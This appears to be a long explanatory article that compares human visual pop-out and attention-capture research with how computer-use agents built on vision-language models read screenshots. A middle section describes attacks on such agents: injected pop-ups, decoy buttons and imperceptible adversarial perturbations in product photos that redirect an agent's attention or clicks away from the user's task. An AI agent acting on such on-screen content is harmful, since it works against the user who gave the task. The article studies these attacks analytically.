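# Visual pop-out as a model for on-screen attacks on computer-use agents

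## What is visual pop-out, and how does a computer-use agent read a screen?

Visual pop-out is the fast detection of an item that differs from everything around it in one simple feature, such as colour. Psychologists have studied it for about half a century, mostly with plain displays of letters and coloured bars. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A pop-up, fake button or doctored image can draw it away from the task its user gave it. Pop-out looks like a good model for this much newer problem, since such items may catch the agent the way a lone red letter catches the eye. Whether the comparison holds depends on what exactly pop-out is and what an agent does with a screen.

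### Finding the red T

When a white screen shows one red T scattered among 31 black Ts, a person asked whether there is a red T can answer almost at once, and would be hardly any faster with only four letters on the screen. If the other letters are instead a mixture of red Ls and black Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the red T. The person has to look for the combination, which takes longer when there are more letters. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used both kinds of display, with 4, 8, 16 and 32 letters, to compare AI models with people.

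The red T is the target, the item the person has to find. Every other letter is a distractor, and the set size is the number of items in the display, including the target. Looking for a red T among black Ts is a feature search, because colour alone is enough to find it. Looking for a red T among red Ls and black Ts is a conjunction search. In the feature search, the red T is also a singleton, an item that differs from all the others in one feature. It isn't a singleton in the conjunction search, because it shares its colour with the Ls and its shape with the black Ts.

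Researchers summarise such a search with a straight line. If n is the set size, the mean response time is roughly

$$RT = a + b\,n$$

where a covers everything that happens once per trial, such as pressing the key, and b is the search slope, the extra time that each added item costs. A slope near zero is the mark of pop-out.

The best-known figures for people come from about 112,000 trials reported in *Reaction time distributions constrain models of visual search* (Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz, 2010). The displays held coloured bars and digits, so they match the red T only in structure. The feature task was to find a red vertical bar among green vertical bars. In the conjunction task, the distractors were green vertical and red horizontal bars. A third, harder task was to find a digital 2 among digital 5s. The 28 observers did about 4,000 trials each, with 3, 6, 12 or 18 items on the screen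 and a target on half the trials, according to *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?* (Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues), which analyses the same data.

Moran, Zehetleitner and colleagues (2013), in *Competitive guided search*, give the slopes as about 1 ms per item for the feature task, 9 for the conjunction task and 43 for the 2 among 5s. Wick fitted the conjunction data again and got 9.2 ms per item with the target present and 25.7 with it absent. Going from 4 to 32 items adds 28 items, so the cost of the larger display is 28 times the slope:

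| Search | Slope (ms per item) | Extra time from 4 to 32 items |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | about 1 | about 28 ms |
| Conjunction, target present | 9.2 | about 258 ms |
| Conjunction, target absent | 25.7 | about 720 ms |
| 2 among 5s | 43 | about 1,200 ms |

A quarter of a second is easy to measure in a laboratory, while 28 ms is very small. The calculation extrapolates beyond the data, since no display in that experiment had more than 18 items. Going from 3 to 18 items, the range the observers saw, adds 138 ms to a conjunction search.

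*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) gives some reason to trust the longer line, because the experiment that set the pattern for the field used up to 30 items. Six subjects looked for a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, and response time rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of letters. When the target was instead a blue letter or an S among the same distractors, each extra item added only 3.1 ms on trials where the target was present. The conjunction search was much slower than the one with coloured bars, at an estimated 60 ms for each item checked. The human slope for conjunction search therefore depends on the materials, and any comparison between a model and people needs to specify who was tested and what they were shown.

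It may take longer to report that nothing is there because a person checks items one at a time, at c milliseconds each, and stops on finding the target. With n items, the person finds the target after (n + 1)/2 checks on average, so the slope of response time against the number of items is c/2. When there is no target, the person has to check all n items, and the slope is c. This predicts a ratio of two to one, which is close to what Treisman and Gelade found. In the later data the ratio is 25.7 to 9.2, or about 2.8, so this simple account does not fit those data without changes.

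Treisman and Gelade explained the pattern by proposing that the visual system registers simple features everywhere at once, while joining features into an object takes attention, one place at a time. Moran and colleagues point out that models that process all items together and models that process them one at a time can each produce flat or steep slopes, so a slope doesn't prove which process produced it. Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, accepts that warning but defends slopes as useful evidence. The dispute continues. Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, built a simulation in which attention never moves separately from the eyes. It fits the 2010 data using eye movements, the blur and crowding of peripheral vision, and the strategy a person adopts for the task.

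None of this affects pop-out as a pattern of behaviour, in which a searcher finds a unique item quickly and the time or effort needed hardly changes with the number of items shown. Researchers can look for that pattern in any system whose time or effort they can measure, whatever mechanism produces it.

A unique item pops out only if the difference between it and its surroundings is large. Wolfe (2020) notes in the review *Visual Search* that an upright line does not pop out among lines tilted by 5 degrees, even though people who look closely can tell them apart. An item's salience is how strongly it differs physically from its surroundings, whatever the task.

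Salience is only part of what decides where people look. In another of Wolfe's examples, a person searches for a T among 21 letters, seven of them green. If the person knows that the T is green, they can mostly ignore the other 14 letters, and the slope falls to about a third of what it was, even though the display is the same. People also find an odd-coloured item faster when the odd item in the previous trial had the same colour. An item's priority is its overall claim on attention, which combines salience, task relevance and past experience. A red singleton that is also the target is both highly salient and highly relevant, so it is a poor guide to what salience does alone.

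### One step of an agent

Most computer-use agents are built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model cannot control the computer directly, so a separate program takes screenshots, passes them to the model, and carries out the actions specified in its output.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for building such agents on Claude models, describes the cycle. For instance, a user asks the agent to put a picture of a cat on the desktop. The model receives that instruction and a screenshot, and returns a request such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down. The developer's program makes the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Google describes the same loop for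 its own models, which choose each next action based on the new screenshot and the ongoing goal.

The model works from still screenshots, so its input omits anything that happens on the screen between them. Several actions can fall in that gap, because current Claude models can request more than one per turn. If a model requests a click, some typing and then a screenshot, it chooses what to type based on an image from before the click. Small text can also be lost, because developers often shrink screenshots before sending them. To recover it, Anthropic provides a zoom action that returns one region of the screen at full resolution.

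Some agents use more than pixels. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* introduces a companion tool for web pages that adds the page's structure to the screenshot, so the agent can act on a particular field or button instead of a screen position. Results from agents that work only from screenshots may not carry over to these agents.

The model first divides the screenshot into a grid of small patches and converts each patch into a vision token, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents it. Patch sizes differ between models. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels gives 40 × 25 = 1,000 vision tokens, and a product photo of 160 by 160 pixels aligned with the grid takes up 25 of them. The model also converts the words of the instruction into tokens and processes the two kinds together.

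What connects them is attention, in a technical sense that has only a loose relation to the human kind. For each token the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares the query of i with the key of every token j that i may draw on, and turns the results into shares:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

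Here q and k are the query and key vectors, and d is the number of entries in each. The quantity inside the exponential is the logit, a raw measure of how well the query and key match. The whole operation is called softmax, and its result, α, is the attention score, the share of weight that token j gets when the model updates token i. The model multiplies each token's value vector by that token's share, adds up the results, and uses the sum to update token i.

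Because the shares sum to one, one token can gain attention only if others lose it. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last logit rises from 0 to 3, the last token's share rises to 0.67, while the first token's share falls to 0.24 and the second's to 0.09, even though their logits haven't changed. Anyone who can alter a small part of a screen could exploit this effect.

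By the same formula, a token with a high logit does not automatically behave like a red T. If one token has a logit of 3 and all the others have a logit of 0, it gets 87% of the weight among four tokens but only 39% among 32, because each of the 31 others also gets a small share. It still has twenty times the weight of any single competitor, but it would need a logit of about 5.3 to get back to 87%. A model could learn to compensate for this, but only experiments can show whether real models do.

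A real model repeats the calculation in successive layers, and each layer has parallel units, known as heads, with their own queries and keys. A button can get a different amount of attention in each head and layer, so no single number describes it. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) therefore measures each head and layer separately, adding up the scores of all the vision tokens in one region and dividing by the total for the whole screenshot. If the 25 tokens of the product photo got 10% of the visual weight in some head, they would have four times their share by area.

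The model then writes its answer one token at a time, with each new token drawing on the instruction, the screenshot and the answer so far. It generates click coordinates in the same way as other text. More weight on a region gives it more influence on the answer, but the answer may still be to click elsewhere or to close a pop-up in that region. "Capture" can therefore mean either that attention scores concentrate on an item the task does not call for, or that the agent acts on that item. A study that measures only one of these effects does not establish whether the other occurred.

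Anthropic advises developers to put the instruction before the screenshot because clicks are more accurate when the description of the target comes first. The company doesn't explain why the order matters, but a likely reason is that in most such models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the image tokens can reflect the task only if the instruction precedes them. The model is then a little like a person who knows before searching that the T is green.

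### What an attacker can put on the screen

A screenshot can contain material from different sources, such as the user's own files, a website's text, a seller's photographs and an advertiser's banner. The model receives all of it as vision tokens, and nothing in the pixels reliably identifies who put them there. Anthropic warns developers that instructions on a web page or inside an image may override the user's instructions.

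Hostile material on a screen can be injected content or an adversarial perturbation. Injected content is visible text, pop-ups or icons that an attacker places on the screen. A decoy is an injected element that the attacker wants the agent to click instead of the target, such as a second download button beside the real one. An adversarial perturbation is a set of small pixel changes, computed to alter a model's behaviour while the image looks nearly unchanged to people. Seip and Hein limit the change in each colour value to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. They say people either miss a change of that size or take the picture for a low-quality one.

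The same product photo could carry injected content or a perturbation. Writing a message across the photo would inject content, but Seip and Hein set that option aside as unrealistic because shoppers would spot it. Anyone can write a pop-up, but Seip and Hein needed full access to a model's internal workings to compute their perturbation. Such access is possible for models whose developers publish the weights.

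In both cases the attacker usually controls very little of the screen. A dishonest seller on a trusted shopping site can choose a product's photo, but not its position in the grid or the rival products around it. An advertiser can fill only the space that the site has sold. Someone who controls a web page, or a script running on it, can do more, such as open a pop-up over the content and choose its size, colour, wording and position. None of these attackers can change the user's instruction or the model. Their position is roughly that of an experimenter in visual search, who can change one item to see how the observer responds.

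### The three claims in the comparison

The idea that a pop-up or an altered photo captures an agent by popping out combines three claims, any one of which could be true even if the other two were false.

**Claim 1 is that detection does not depend on the number of items.** Researchers test this in people by measuring the search slope. If the claim holds for agents, a crowded page offers no protection, because a hostile item should be as easy to detect among fifty links as among five. There is some reason to doubt this, since each added token takes a share of the softmax weight.

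**The second claim is that the item gets priority even when it is irrelevant to the task.** The red T display cannot test this, because the red letter is the target. A test needs an odd item that doesn't help with the search, for example one red L when people are looking for a T among Ls. If the red L slows them down, it has probably drawn their attention. In an encyclopedia entry on *Visual Search*, Wolfe (2025) writes that a salient item grabs attention largely independently of what the observer wants, but also lists when and why this happens among the field's current questions. Attacks on agents depend heavily on this claim, because users don't ask for the pop-up.

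**Claim 3 is that physical distinctness is the cause.** A typical pop-up is large and bright, covers everything else, and contains words telling the reader to click. An agent that clicks on it may be responding to the look or to the words. To find out which, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other fixed, either by putting the same words in a plain grey box or by removing the relevant words from the bright box. If the same words draw as many clicks in the plain box as in the bright one, the bright box's look was not the reason. Adversarial perturbations test the claim in another way. A perturbed photo looks hardly more distinct to people than the original, so if it draws a model's attention anyway, either distinctness is not the cause or the model responds to a kind of distinctness that people cannot see.

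## Does a salient item capture human attention whatever the task?

Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s about whether a salient item draws people's attention when it is irrelevant to their task. Both sides agree that such an item stands out, and largely agree on why. They disagree about whether someone looking for something else can stop the item from getting priority (claim 2).

### Why a singleton stands out

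Treisman and Gelade's theory, in which only joining features takes attention, explains why a red T stands out among black Ts. The visual system analyses dimensions such as colour, orientation and brightness separately, and nothing else in the scene is red. A person can therefore detect red before joining any features, however many black Ts there are.

On this theory, a feature can affect behaviour even when the person isn't attending to the item that has it, so an irrelevant colour could distract them.

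*Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary by 21 researchers from opposing camps, estimates that probably no more than two dozen visual dimensions can guide attention. It reports broad agreement that colour is one of them and that the presence or absence of an intersection between lines is not.

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a computer program that implements the idea of a parallel feature stage. The program takes a colour image and produces a salience map, which gives each location a single number for how much it stands out.

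The program first compares each point with its surroundings by subtracting a coarse version of the image from a finer one. A red dot on a white page leaves a large difference, but the middle of an entirely red page leaves none. Repeating this at several scales gives 42 feature maps: 6 for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation.

Simply adding up the maps would be a mistake, because a lone red item appears strongly in only a few of them, and many weaker peaks in the rest could drown it out. The program therefore rescales every map to run from 0 to the same maximum, M, and then multiplies it by

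$$(M - \bar{m})^2$$

where m̄ is the average height of all the local peaks in that map except the highest.

Suppose M is 10 and the screen shows one red T among black Ts. In an idealised colour map, the red T gives a peak of 10 and the black Ts give peaks that average 1, so the multiplier is (10 − 1)² = 81. In the orientation map, every T looks the same, so all the peaks are 10 and the multiplier is (10 − 10)² = 0. This boosts the colour map and reduces the orientation map to zero, so the red T ends up as the highest point.

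With one red T, the number of black Ts doesn't affect the multiplier. Their peaks average 1 whether there are 3 of them or 31, so the multiplier stays at 81, which restates claim 1 in numbers. A second red T lowers the multiplier, especially on a sparse screen. With two red Ts and two black ones, the peaks other than the highest are 10, 1 and 1, which average 4, so the multiplier falls to 36. With two red Ts and 30 black ones, it falls only to about 76.

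The program combines the maps and moves its focus to the highest point. It then blocks that location for a while so that its focus can move to the next highest. When Itti and colleagues gave it displays with one item of a unique colour, orientation, brightness or size, it always went to that item first, however many others there were. When the target was a red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, the search time rose linearly with the number of distractors. In one photograph, the program went first to an orange telephone box.

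The program would have selected the telephone box whatever a person was looking for, because no term in its formula refers to a task. A user can give one feature more weight than another, but Krasovskaya and MacInnes (2019), in *Salience Models*, note that the program has no component for meaning, knowledge of the world or intentions. It also can't respond to a feature it has no map for. It is therefore useful for defining physical distinctness but incomplete as a model of human attention.

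### How the task changes priority

Guided Search, a model that Wolfe has revised repeatedly since about 1990, adds the missing part. Knowledge of the target changes how much each feature counts, as when someone who knows that the T is green skips most of the other letters. In a simplified form, the priority of item i is

$$P_i = w_S S_i + w_T T_i$$

where S is the item's salience, T is how well it matches what the person is looking for, and the two w's are weights. The full model has more terms, including one for past experience.

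For example, a person might be looking for a green circle among green diamonds and one red diamond. In this illustration, the red diamond has a salience of 9 and a match of 0, and the green circle has a salience of 6 and a match of 10. If salience has a weight of 1 and match has a weight of 0.2, the red diamond scores 9 and the circle scores 8, so attention goes to the diamond first. If the weight of match rises to 0.5, the circle scores 11 and attention goes to it first, although the diamond is as salient as before.

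Much of the capture debate is about how much control people have over these weights in the first fraction of a second. If salience alone guides the first sweep over a display, the red diamond draws attention whenever it is the most salient item, and the person's goals take effect too late to prevent it. If people can set the weights in advance, the red diamond need not distract them at all.

### The additional singleton paradigm

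In *Cross-dimensional perceptual selectivity*, Theeuwes (1991) used displays with two singletons, a target and one that was never relevant. He concluded that people could not restrict their attention to the relevant dimension when they searched the whole display in parallel.

This design, the additional singleton paradigm, became the standard test of claim 2. In a typical version, people look for the only circle among diamonds and report the tilt of a small line inside it. On half the trials, one diamond is a different colour. People know this diamond is never the target, but they still respond more slowly when it is present. Theeuwes (1992), in *Perceptual selectivity for color and form*, found that even extended practice did not give people complete control over their attention.

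The target in these experiments popped out. Theeuwes found that search time stayed flat across displays of 5, 7 and 9 items, as he recalls in a later review, *The Attentional Capture Debate* (Theeuwes, 2023). When he made the colour difference less salient than the shape difference, the coloured item stopped interfering. That fits the salience map model, in which attention goes to the most salient location.

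A coloured item might slow responses by making the decision harder, even if it doesn't draw attention. Kim and Cave (1999), in *Top-down and bottom-up attentional control*, tested this with probes, small extra stimuli that people respond to quickly if they are already attending to the probe's location. While people looked for a square among circles, an irrelevant colour singleton drew attention to its location within 100 ms, but only if it was far from the target.

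More recent work also places the interference early. In a conference abstract, *Where Attention is Captured*, Kwon, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a colour singleton slowed people's search for a line of a particular orientation without making them less accurate. When a mask covered the target's location immediately after the display, the singleton also made people less accurate. Apparently, the singleton delayed when people took in information about the target. Without the mask, they could make up for the delay by taking longer.

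### When people look for something specific

Folk, Remington and Johnston reached nearly the opposite conclusion at about the same time as Theeuwes, using a different method. They flashed a salient cue at a random location shortly before the search display, so the cue didn't predict where the target would be. If the cue captures attention anyway, people should respond faster when the target happens to appear in the same place. According to *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures* (Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck, 2023), this usually happens only when the cue matches what people are looking for. A red cue captures the attention of someone looking for a red letter, while an equally salient cue in another colour does not. Psychologists call this contingent capture, because it depends on the person's goal.

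In 1994, Bacon and Egeth offered a way to reconcile the two results. They proposed that when the target is always the only odd shape, people can look for anything odd instead of for a circle, a strategy they called singleton-detection mode. A red diamond is also odd, so it would draw their attention. To prevent this strategy, Bacon and Egeth mixed in displays where the target was not the only odd shape, so that people had to look for the circle itself, which is known as feature-search mode. The coloured item then no longer slowed people down.

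In the priority formula, the red diamond in Theeuwes's task had a high match as well as high salience. The instructions made it irrelevant, but people adopted a strategy of looking for "something odd", and the diamond met that description.

One weakness of this argument is that mixed shapes also make the target less salient, so Bacon and Egeth changed the display along with the strategy. In 2006 Leber and Egeth trained one group to look for any odd shape and another to look for a particular one, then gave both groups the same displays, in which either strategy would work. Gaspelin and colleagues report that the coloured distractor slowed the first group by 20 ms and the second by 6 ms, too little to distinguish from zero. Search slopes were below 2 ms per item in both groups, so the target popped out for everyone. Since the displays were identical, the difference must have come from what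 people had learned to look for.

Stilwell and Anderson (2025), in *Signal suppression makes search less effortful*, compared the two kinds of search using the same distractor colours and a separate group of 32 students for each. Every display had six shapes. In one experiment, the students looked for a particular shape, such as a diamond, among hexagons, ovals, triangles and others. In the other, they looked for the odd shape out, either a diamond among circles or a circle among diamonds. The irrelevant singleton was either highly salient, such as red among blue, or less salient, such as teal among blue. The researchers measured response times and where the eyes moved first.

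| Effect of the singleton | Looking for a particular shape | Looking for the odd shape |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, high salience | 23 ms faster | 117 ms slower |
| Response time, low salience | 25 ms faster | 91 ms slower |
| First eye movements to it, high salience | 8.8 points fewer | 24.9 points more |
| First eye movements to it, low salience | 5.4 points fewer | 22.6 points more |

The eye-movement figures are percentage-point differences between the singleton and an average ordinary distractor. The same colours drew the eyes in one task and repelled them in the other, where the more salient colour repelled them more. Students looking for a particular shape even seemed to prefer the more salient colour. When they could change the distractor's colour for the next block by squeezing a grip as hard as they could, they ended up with that colour in about 66% of blocks.

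Salience still affected people who were looking for the odd shape, but only briefly. Among the fastest quarter of first eye movements, which began after about 190 ms, the highly salient singleton led an ordinary distractor by 33 points, and the less salient one led by 22. Among the slowest quarter, which began after about 380 ms, the highly salient singleton led by only 11 points and the less salient one by 17. Whether more salience appears to mean more capture can therefore depend on which eye movements are measured.

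### Suppression

People looked at the singleton less than at the other distractors, and they responded faster when it was there. If it had simply failed to capture attention, they would have looked at it as often as at the others. Gaspelin and Luck proposed the signal suppression hypothesis to explain this, and set it out in full in 2018. Like Theeuwes, they hold that a salient item always generates a signal that competes for attention, but they add that people can inhibit the signal before attention moves. In the priority formula, this would mean subtracting something from the red item's score.

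Much of the evidence comes from eye movements and from letters that flash briefly on top of the shapes. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment that Gaspelin and colleagues cite, the first eye movement went to the target on more than 45% of trials, to any given ordinary distractor on 12%, and to the colour singleton on 5%. The letters also measure attention, because people are more likely to report a letter from a place they were attending to.

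Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer (2025), in *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression*, used the letters to find out what people need to know about a distractor to suppress it. Each trial consisted of three to five brief displays of four shapes, and participants counted how many contained the target shape. The last display had a letter on each shape. If the singleton always had the same colour, people reported 20% of the letters on it, compared with 39% on ordinary distractors and 64% on the target. (These figures are for displays that contained a target.)

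In a second experiment, the singleton and the other items swapped colours at random, so a display might have one green shape among red ones or the reverse. The suppression vanished, and people reported 24% of the letters on the singleton and 26% of those on the other items. It returned in a third experiment, where the colours were picked at random from a set of eight. People then reported 30% of the letters on the singleton and 38% of those on the other items. People can therefore learn to avoid the odd colour without knowing which colour it will be. Drisdelle and colleagues suggest that avoiding it isn't worthwhile with two colours, because the colour to avoid in one display is often the target's colour in the next. Even with two colours, the singleton drew no more attention than the other items when a target was present.

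People also need practice to suppress a distractor. Vatterott and Vecera changed the distractor's colour from one block of trials to the next. Each new colour captured attention in the first half of its block but not in the second. An unfamiliar distractor may therefore capture attention until a person has seen it often enough to suppress it.

### A narrow window instead?

Theeuwes accepts that people sometimes ignore salient items, but he thinks they do it without suppressing anything. In his account, a person takes in all the items within an attentional window together, and the window's size depends on how hard the target is to find. If the target is salient, the window covers the whole display and the most salient item captures attention. If the target is hard to find, the window shrinks and moves from one clump of items to the next. An item outside the window has no effect, however salient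 it is.

The responses are faster because someone who knows that the target is green can skip red items, which leaves fewer to check. Theeuwes points to an experiment by Lien and colleagues with six items, in which responses took 688 ms when no items were red, 677 ms when one was and 641 ms when three were. Each red item saved about 11 to 16 ms, as expected if people were skipping the red items.

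A 1988 experiment by Jonides and Yantis also fits this account. People looked for a particular letter in displays of 3, 5 or 7 letters, one of which was red. The red letter was the target no more often than chance. Search time rose just as steeply with the number of letters when the target was red as when it was not, which suggests that the red letter did not capture attention. Theeuwes argues that the letters were hard to tell apart, which kept the attentional window small. In 2007 he, Belopolsky, Zwaan and Kramer tested this by controlling how widely people spread their attention before a search. An irrelevant colour singleton slowed people who had first attended to the whole display, but not those who had focused on its centre.

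In another experiment, from 2004, Theeuwes had people look for a diamond among mixed shapes. With 5 or 9 other items, each additional item added about 12 ms to the search, and a colour singleton did not slow it. With 12 or 20, additional items did not lengthen the search, but the singleton slowed it by about 65 ms according to the text of his review, or 80 ms according to a figure caption. Adding items had made the target easier to find, because the shapes were closer together and most of the additional ones were circles, but it also made the singleton harder to ignore. If this holds generally, a crowd of similar items does not prevent a singleton from distracting people and may even make distraction more likely.

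Gaspelin and colleagues object that an attentional window narrow enough to shut out the colour of a distant item would also shut out its shape. Yet people's first eye movements go to the target far more often than to any other item, so they must have registered its shape from a distance, and it is hard to see how they could do that while missing the brightest colour contrast on the screen. The critics also cite easy searches in which the salient item did not capture attention. Search time barely rose with the number of items in Leber and Egeth's experiment, and it rose by only 6 ms per item in one contingent-capture study, so attention should have been spread widely in both.

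Theeuwes partly answers this by arguing that slopes don't adequately test whether a search was parallel, because the attentional window can vary in size during a search and someone who checks items in large clumps may produce a fairly flat slope. This protects his account from some of the counterexamples, but it also removes the easiest way of telling how large the window was, so a fair test has to control the window directly.

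*Ignoring Salient Distractors Inside and Outside the Attentional Window* (Ma, Luck and Gaspelin, in press at the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*) attempted such a test. Its displays had a small outlined shape inside a large one, with a ring of eight coloured disks between them, one a different colour from the rest. People had to spread their attention over an area that included the disks to name the large shape, but could concentrate on the centre to name the small one.

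The researchers recorded brain activity from 24 students and looked for the N2pc, a change in voltage at the back of the head that accompanies a shift of attention to one side. The odd disk produced a clear N2pc of −1.2 microvolts when it was the target. When people were naming the large shape, the N2pc averaged 0.0 microvolts, although the disk lay inside the window. In a second experiment, the odd disk slowed responses by 5 ms when attention was spread and 1 ms when it was focused, neither reliably different from zero. The 5 ms result is weak evidence for no effect, since the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the disk didn't slow responses as if it did. Later experiments in the series, some with more salient disks, also found no capture.

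These results count against the idea that anything salient inside the attentional window captures attention. They don't fully settle the dispute, because participants named a large outline instead of searching for a salient target, and capture is most dependable in that kind of search. Ma and colleagues avoided such a search because people looking for an odd item normally have both a wide window and a readiness to attend to odd things, so either could explain any capture.

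### Abrupt onsets

The distractors discussed so far differed from their neighbours in colour, and most appeared at the same time as everything else. An abrupt onset is an item that suddenly appears where there was nothing before. Jonides and Yantis found that a letter that appeared this way drew attention even though it was no more likely than any other to be the target, while a uniquely coloured letter did not draw attention.

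An abrupt onset can attract the eyes strongly without scoring highest on a measure of salience. The conference abstract *Salience does not always equal distraction* (York, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a colour singleton, an abrupt onset and an item that was both. Participants moved their eyes at a fixed signal, and the experimenters varied how long the display had been visible before it. The plain onset attracted the eyes more strongly and for longer than the other two items, though the effect weakened when the eye movement came later. In a separate test, the plain onset was the least salient of the three. A follow-up in which the same people did both tests found the same pattern.

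Oddly, adding a unique colour made a sudden onset more salient but less distracting. Stilwell and Anderson mention a possible reason when discussing earlier work. A sudden onset may be too strong to suppress unless it has another feature, such as a colour, that people can suppress. The result weakens claim 3 for people, since the most salient of the three items was not the most distracting. It does not show that meaning matters more than appearance, because a sudden onset is also a physical event.

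Onsets don't capture attention in every task either. Schmid and Ansorge (2022), in *Novel tests of capture by irrelevant abrupt onsets*, had 23 students look for a red letter among four letters. Shortly beforehand, four white dots flashed around one of the locations. The students were no faster when the dots had marked the target's location, whether the search was easy (the other letters were green and blue) or harder (pink and orange). Schmid and Ansorge included the harder search to test a suggestion that onsets always capture attention, but that people recover too quickly in an easy search for the effect to show. Zivony and Lamy did find an effect of irrelevant onsets in a similar difficult search, so the disagreement extends to onsets.

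The distinction between abrupt onsets and colour singletons matters for on-screen attacks. A pop-up that opens while a person is reading is an abrupt onset, but in a single screenshot given to an agent it is a static part of the image, so the evidence on colour singletons is the closer parallel.

### How far the human evidence goes

Claim 1 is well supported for people. Researchers in both camps find that people detect some targets about equally fast in small and large displays, and they use such displays to test their theories. The salience map shows how a simple calculation can produce the same result.

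Claim 2 holds only under conditions that are still in dispute. An irrelevant singleton reliably gets priority when people are looking for something odd, but in that case it partly matches what they are looking for. When people are looking for a particular shape or colour, they can often ignore the singleton or even avoid it, especially after practice, though sudden onsets may be an exception. Researchers have not settled whether people do this by suppressing the singleton's signal, favouring the target's features or narrowing their attention.

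Even where capture is strongest in these experiments, it mostly affects attention and eye movements, and seldom the final choice. In Stilwell and Anderson's odd-shape search, the singleton slowed students by up to 117 ms, but they answered incorrectly on only 2 to 3% of trials whether or not it was present.

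## Do vision-language models show pop-out?

Pop-out in people shows up mainly in response times, which mean little for a vision-language model, so researchers have measured how often a model answers correctly as the number of distractors grows, and how much text a reasoning model generates before it answers. On both measures, capable models find an item of a unique colour about as easily in a crowded display as in a sparse one, as claim 1 predicts. The results for other features are mixed.

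### Accuracy in crowded displays

*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) adapted the search for a 2 among 5s. Each image was a white square, 400 by 400 pixels, with one target digit and 0 to 99 distractors, all at random positions and angles. In one version, the model had to name the quarter of the image containing the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In another, it had to give the target's coordinates. The main models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, all from 2024 and now several generations old.

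In the colour search, the target differed in colour from every distractor, like a red 2 among blue 5s. In the shape search, all the digits had the same colour. In the combined search, the distractors for a red 2 included both red 5s and blue 2s.

Ninety people provided a baseline, 30 for each of the study's three experiments. The 30 people in this experiment saw each image for three seconds and then had to answer. With this time limit, a slow search leads to a wrong answer, so accuracy can stand in for response time.

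| | Colour search | Shape search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 85% (r = 0.017) | about 56% (r = −0.267) | about 41% (r = −0.244) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% (r = −0.065) | about 59% (r = −0.159) | about 37% (r = −0.219) |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 55% (r = 0.010) | about 42% (r = −0.100) | about 31% (r = −0.100) |

The approximate figures are averages of the accuracy that Burden and colleagues report for each quarter of the image. The r values are correlations between the number of distractors and whether the answer was right. A correlation isn't a slope, but it can be converted into one. If p is the overall accuracy and s is the standard deviation of the number of distractors, the change in accuracy per added distractor is

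$$b = r\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s}$$

If the trials were spread evenly from 0 to 99 distractors, s is about 28.9, and the correlation of −0.267 means GPT-4o's accuracy in the shape search fell by about 45 percentage points across that range. Its accuracy fell by about 41 points in the combined search and didn't fall in the colour search, where Claude's accuracy fell by about 10 points.

A flat line is evidence of pop-out only if accuracy is also high. Llama 3.2 11B, a smaller model, had a correlation of 0.015 in the colour search, but its accuracy was hardly better than chance, so it had little room to fall. Of these models, only GPT-4o comes close to the human pattern.

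Even GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time, which is odd for an item that pops out. Some of these errors probably came from reporting the digit's location rather than finding it. Claude named the right quarter for 94% of the uniquely coloured targets at the bottom left but only 26% of those at the top left. Yet it gave precise coordinates for such targets, which would be hard to explain if it had not detected them.

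GPT-4o also seems to have benefited from the target's colour even when the prompt didn't mention it. Burden and colleagues note that the prompt for the combined search had to give both colour and digit, while the other searches needed only the digit. In the colour search, GPT-4o was therefore looking for a 2, which was easier to find because it was the only red item.

In another experiment, the target was a circle slightly larger than the other circles, which numbered up to 49. GPT-4o found the largest of three target sizes 83% of the time, and its accuracy did not reliably decline as distractors were added. It found the medium target 72% of the time, with a small decline, and the smallest 43% of the time, with a steeper one. People scored 96%, 88% and 59%. As in human vision, an item has to differ enough from its surroundings to pop out. Claude's accuracy declined at all three sizes as distractors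 were added.

In the third experiment, the odd item was a shaded sphere that appeared to be lit from the opposite direction to the rest. GPT-4o and people were both most accurate when the odd sphere was lit from below. GPT-4o scored 73% with lighting from below and 55% with lighting from above, while people scored 91% and 81%. GPT-4o therefore shared a human bias, but its accuracy was too low to count as pop-out.

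### Training and internal activations

Burden and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the shape search, using displays with at most 49 distractors. Its accuracy, averaged over the four quarters, rose from about 57% to 67% with 10 training examples, 80% with 100 and 83% with 1,000. The improvement extended to displays with 50 to 99 distractors and partly to a search for a T among Ls, but not to the combined search. Accuracy still fell as the number of distractors grew, so training did not make the target pop out.

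Some of the improvement may have come from better reporting. Before training, GPT-4o named the right quarter for only 30% of targets at the top left. After training on 1,000 examples, it did so for 89%, and its preference for some quarters had almost disappeared.

The researchers examined the internal activations of Llama 3.2 90B, whose weights are public. They trained probes, small classifiers that try to read task-relevant information from those activations. The probes succeeded at earlier layers for the colour search than for the other two, and needed the deepest layers for the combined search. This fits the idea that finding a single feature takes less processing than finding a combination. The evidence is limited because a probe can detect information that the model never uses, and Llama found the uniquely coloured digit only 55% of the time.

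### Up to 256 items

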